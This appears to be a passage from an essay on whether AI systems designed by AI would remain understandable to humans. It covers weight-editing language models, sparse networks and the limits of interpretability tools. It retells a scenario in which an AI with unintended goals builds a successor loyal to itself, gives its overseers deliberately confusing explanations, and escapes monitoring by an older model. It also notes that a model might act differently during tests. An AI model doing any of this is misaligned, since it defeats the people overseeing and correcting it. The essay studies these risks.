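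Automated researchers could also write more than people can read. Lermen estimates that 10,000 of them writing 1,000 tokens a second would produce about a trillion tokens a day, while a thousand people reading full time could read about 100 million words a day, roughly one ten-thousandth as much. If the number of agents grew with the world's AI computing capacity, the ratio would rise from about ten thousand to about a million within four years. Even if an agent documented its successor's design honestly and completely, the records might be too long for anyone to read.

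This comparison exaggerates the difficulty somewhat, because people don't have to read everything. If one work record in a thousand showed the same bad habit, a random sample of 3,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one example. But sampling would probably miss a single hidden change to the successor's training code, and the readers would still have to recognize a bad habit when they saw it.

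### Language models that edit weights

In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026), Takehi and colleagues at MIT tested whether a general-purpose language model can read and rewrite another network's weights without gradient descent. They call this weight-space programming. They report that the models could identify the game a small network had learned to play and the language a tiny transformer had learned from. The models also repaired a failing control network by changing 3.5% of its weights. In the largest example, changing 131,072 (0.016%) of a language model's 0.8 billion weights raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%.

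That gain probably doesn't mean the edit taught the model much mathematics. *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (2026) reports that an edit stopped a language model of this size from repeating itself in a loop, and that Takehi and colleagues found they could remove an obstacle but not add an ability the model lacked. That limit may not last, since *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) claims that an agent can write new capabilities into a language model's weights, and *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers* (2026) describes agents that write a network's weights from scratch.

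If AI agents commonly built networks by writing the weights directly, people would lose some of the evidence they now use to understand models. These networks would have no training data to inspect, no falling loss to watch, and no versions saved during training to compare. But an agent that had a reason for changing a weight could record that reason, which gradient descent can't do.

Such a record would be useful only if the agent understood the edit. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* points out that an agent could find a successful edit by search, without understanding it. In the game experiment, the prompt also told the model what each of the network's inputs represented, which made the weights easier to interpret. *WeightBench* (2026), a set of tests for this skill, raises the same concern about trial and error when an agent can run the network as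 often as it likes. An agent that found an edit this way might write a convincing but incorrect explanation of why the edit worked.

### Building from explicit parts

The best reason to expect AI-designed systems to be easier to understand is that nobody designs the internal workings of current ones. Gradient descent can produce a tangle of overlapping rules. An AI designer that understood how the network worked could replace those rules with explicit parts.

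*AI 2027* argues that designing networks directly would also make AI systems more capable. Gradient descent can get stuck when only a large change would improve the network further, but a designer who understood the network could make that change. Language models also tend to learn separate rules for particular cases when one general method would be better. For example, they are much worse at arithmetic than a pocket calculator, and a designer could build an exact calculator into the network. The work would need a lot of thought but relatively little compute, so it would suit a lab with plenty of automated researchers and too few chips.

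In the scenario, AI systems first explain tiny networks, extract better algorithms from them, and then apply the methods that scale to larger networks. Parts of this are already possible. *WeightBench* notes that a compiler called Tracr can turn a symbolic program into transformer weights. People can understand that transformer because they know the program. But someone has to write the program first, and nobody knows how to write one that does what a leading language model does.

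Researchers can also make a network easier to understand by restricting its connections. In late 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers in which nearly all the weights had to be zero. They could then trace how a network completed simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. A few units detected the opening mark and its type, and attention copied the type to the end. The mechanisms for such tasks were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary networks that predicted text equally well.

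But these sparse networks needed 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary networks of similar ability. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, using 100 times as much compute would cancel out a little over four years of progress. No company in a close race would accept that for its main product. Automated research might reduce the extra compute, particularly if some of it is needed only because the chips were designed for networks with few zero weights. A laboratory would have to ask for this work, because agents that only tried to raise a model's score would have no reason to do it.

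Even a system made entirely of explicit parts might be too large to understand. Someone who read 1,000 lines of code an hour for 2,000 hours a year would need 500 years to read a billion lines, even if the code were clear. People cope with large programs by dividing them into parts and trusting short descriptions of what each part does. An AI designer would probably need to divide its work too, because it couldn't consider everything at once either. But if it could keep far more in mind than a person, it might stop dividing while the parts were still too complicated for us to understand.

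### The designer's need to verify its successor

An AI system might want to understand its successor for its own purposes. In *AI 2027*, a system called Agent-4 has developed goals that its company didn't intend, and the company assigns it to design Agent-5. Agent-4 wants Agent-5 to serve it, but, like the people who trained Agent-4, it can't rely on training to produce the goals it intends. It therefore works out how its own network functions and rewrites much of it as "readable (albeit very long and arcane) code", which becomes Agent-5.

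The argument applies only if the designer has lasting goals and can't protect them just by testing its successor. An agent that improves a training script may have no such goals. If it does, it would have a strong incentive to inspect the successor's workings rather than rely on tests alone, because a successor that recognized a test could behave well during it and differently afterward.

But people may not be able to understand a successor even if the AI that designed it can. In the scenario, Agent-4 tells the company's researchers that its work is too complicated for them and gives needlessly confusing explanations, because clear ones might help them correct its goals. Even an honest AI designer might write for a reader with its own speed and memory. Researchers are already adapting networks to AI agents. *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (2026) describes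 training image-recognition networks with rehearsals of the edits that language-model agents will later make. This may help agents correct the networks without helping people understand them.

Older AI systems might not be able to explain newer ones to people. In *AI 2027*, Agent-3 has to monitor Agent-4 but can't understand its vector reasoning any better than humans can understand Agent-3's. A chain of monitors would help only if each one could understand the next.

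A cooperative designer could give people something easier to check than a full explanation, such as a proof that its successor has some property. A small, trusted program could check the proof, as Lean does in mathematics. This could work for a precise property, such as a limit on which files a program can change, but nobody knows how to define "shares our goals" precisely enough for a computer to check.

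The same need for verification could also discourage a jump to a new paradigm, because a designer whose methods worked only on gradient-trained networks would be least able to verify a completely different kind of successor. *AI 2027* describes Agent-5 as "arguably a completely new paradigm, though neural networks will still be involved", but Agent-4 designs it only after learning to understand its own network. If a real designer followed the same order, a jump to a legible new paradigm would come only after a large advance in interpretability. People might also benefit from that advance if the designer shared it.

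### What each depth of change would do to present methods

Interpretability researchers have several tools besides monitors and probes. One is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal vectors into features that people can try to label. Researchers fit these tools to a particular model, so adapting them to even a routine new version takes some work.

| Depth | Design | Internal workings | Reasoning as it runs |
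|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Familiar | Tools work after refitting | Usually still in text |
| 2 | One new part to learn | Most tools work after some adaptation | Usually still in text |
| 3 | A new architecture or objective | Probes and autoencoders probably work; tools for particular parts may not | Could move from text to vectors |
| 4 | Mostly unfamiliar | Tools for neural networks may have nothing to examine | Could take any form |

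Changes at depths 1 and 2 would mostly leave existing methods useful. A new optimizer changes how training reaches the weights, but researchers can examine those weights as before. With mixture of experts, they also have to track which experts handled each token. But a change of settings can sometimes make a model's reasoning harder to read. If training strongly rewarded short answers, for instance, a model might develop a shorthand that people couldn't follow.

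A depth 3 change could hurt interpretability much more while still counting as a refinement. A model that reasoned in vectors would still be a neural network trained by gradient descent, but chain-of-thought monitors would have no text to read. Removing attention would leave no attention patterns to inspect, though probes could still examine the model's internal vectors. In the MIT study, the language model could tell which of two models was sycophantic when it saw their attention patterns, but not from the weights alone.

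At depth 4, the effect on interpretability depends on what replaces gradient-trained networks. Probes and autoencoders would be useless on a program made of symbolic rules, but programmers could read the rules, run them one step at a time and perhaps prove properties of them. If the replacement relied on physical effects, as Thompson's circuit did, people might know every detail of its design and still be unable to explain how it works. Most present tools would still work on an ordinary transformer whose weights an agent had written directly.

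A jump to a new paradigm would also make new interpretability tools harder to test. Researchers can check a tool on a transformer made with Tracr because they already know the right explanation. Automated researchers might produce tools for a new kind of system within days, but people would need similar test cases, with independently known answers, before they could trust the results.
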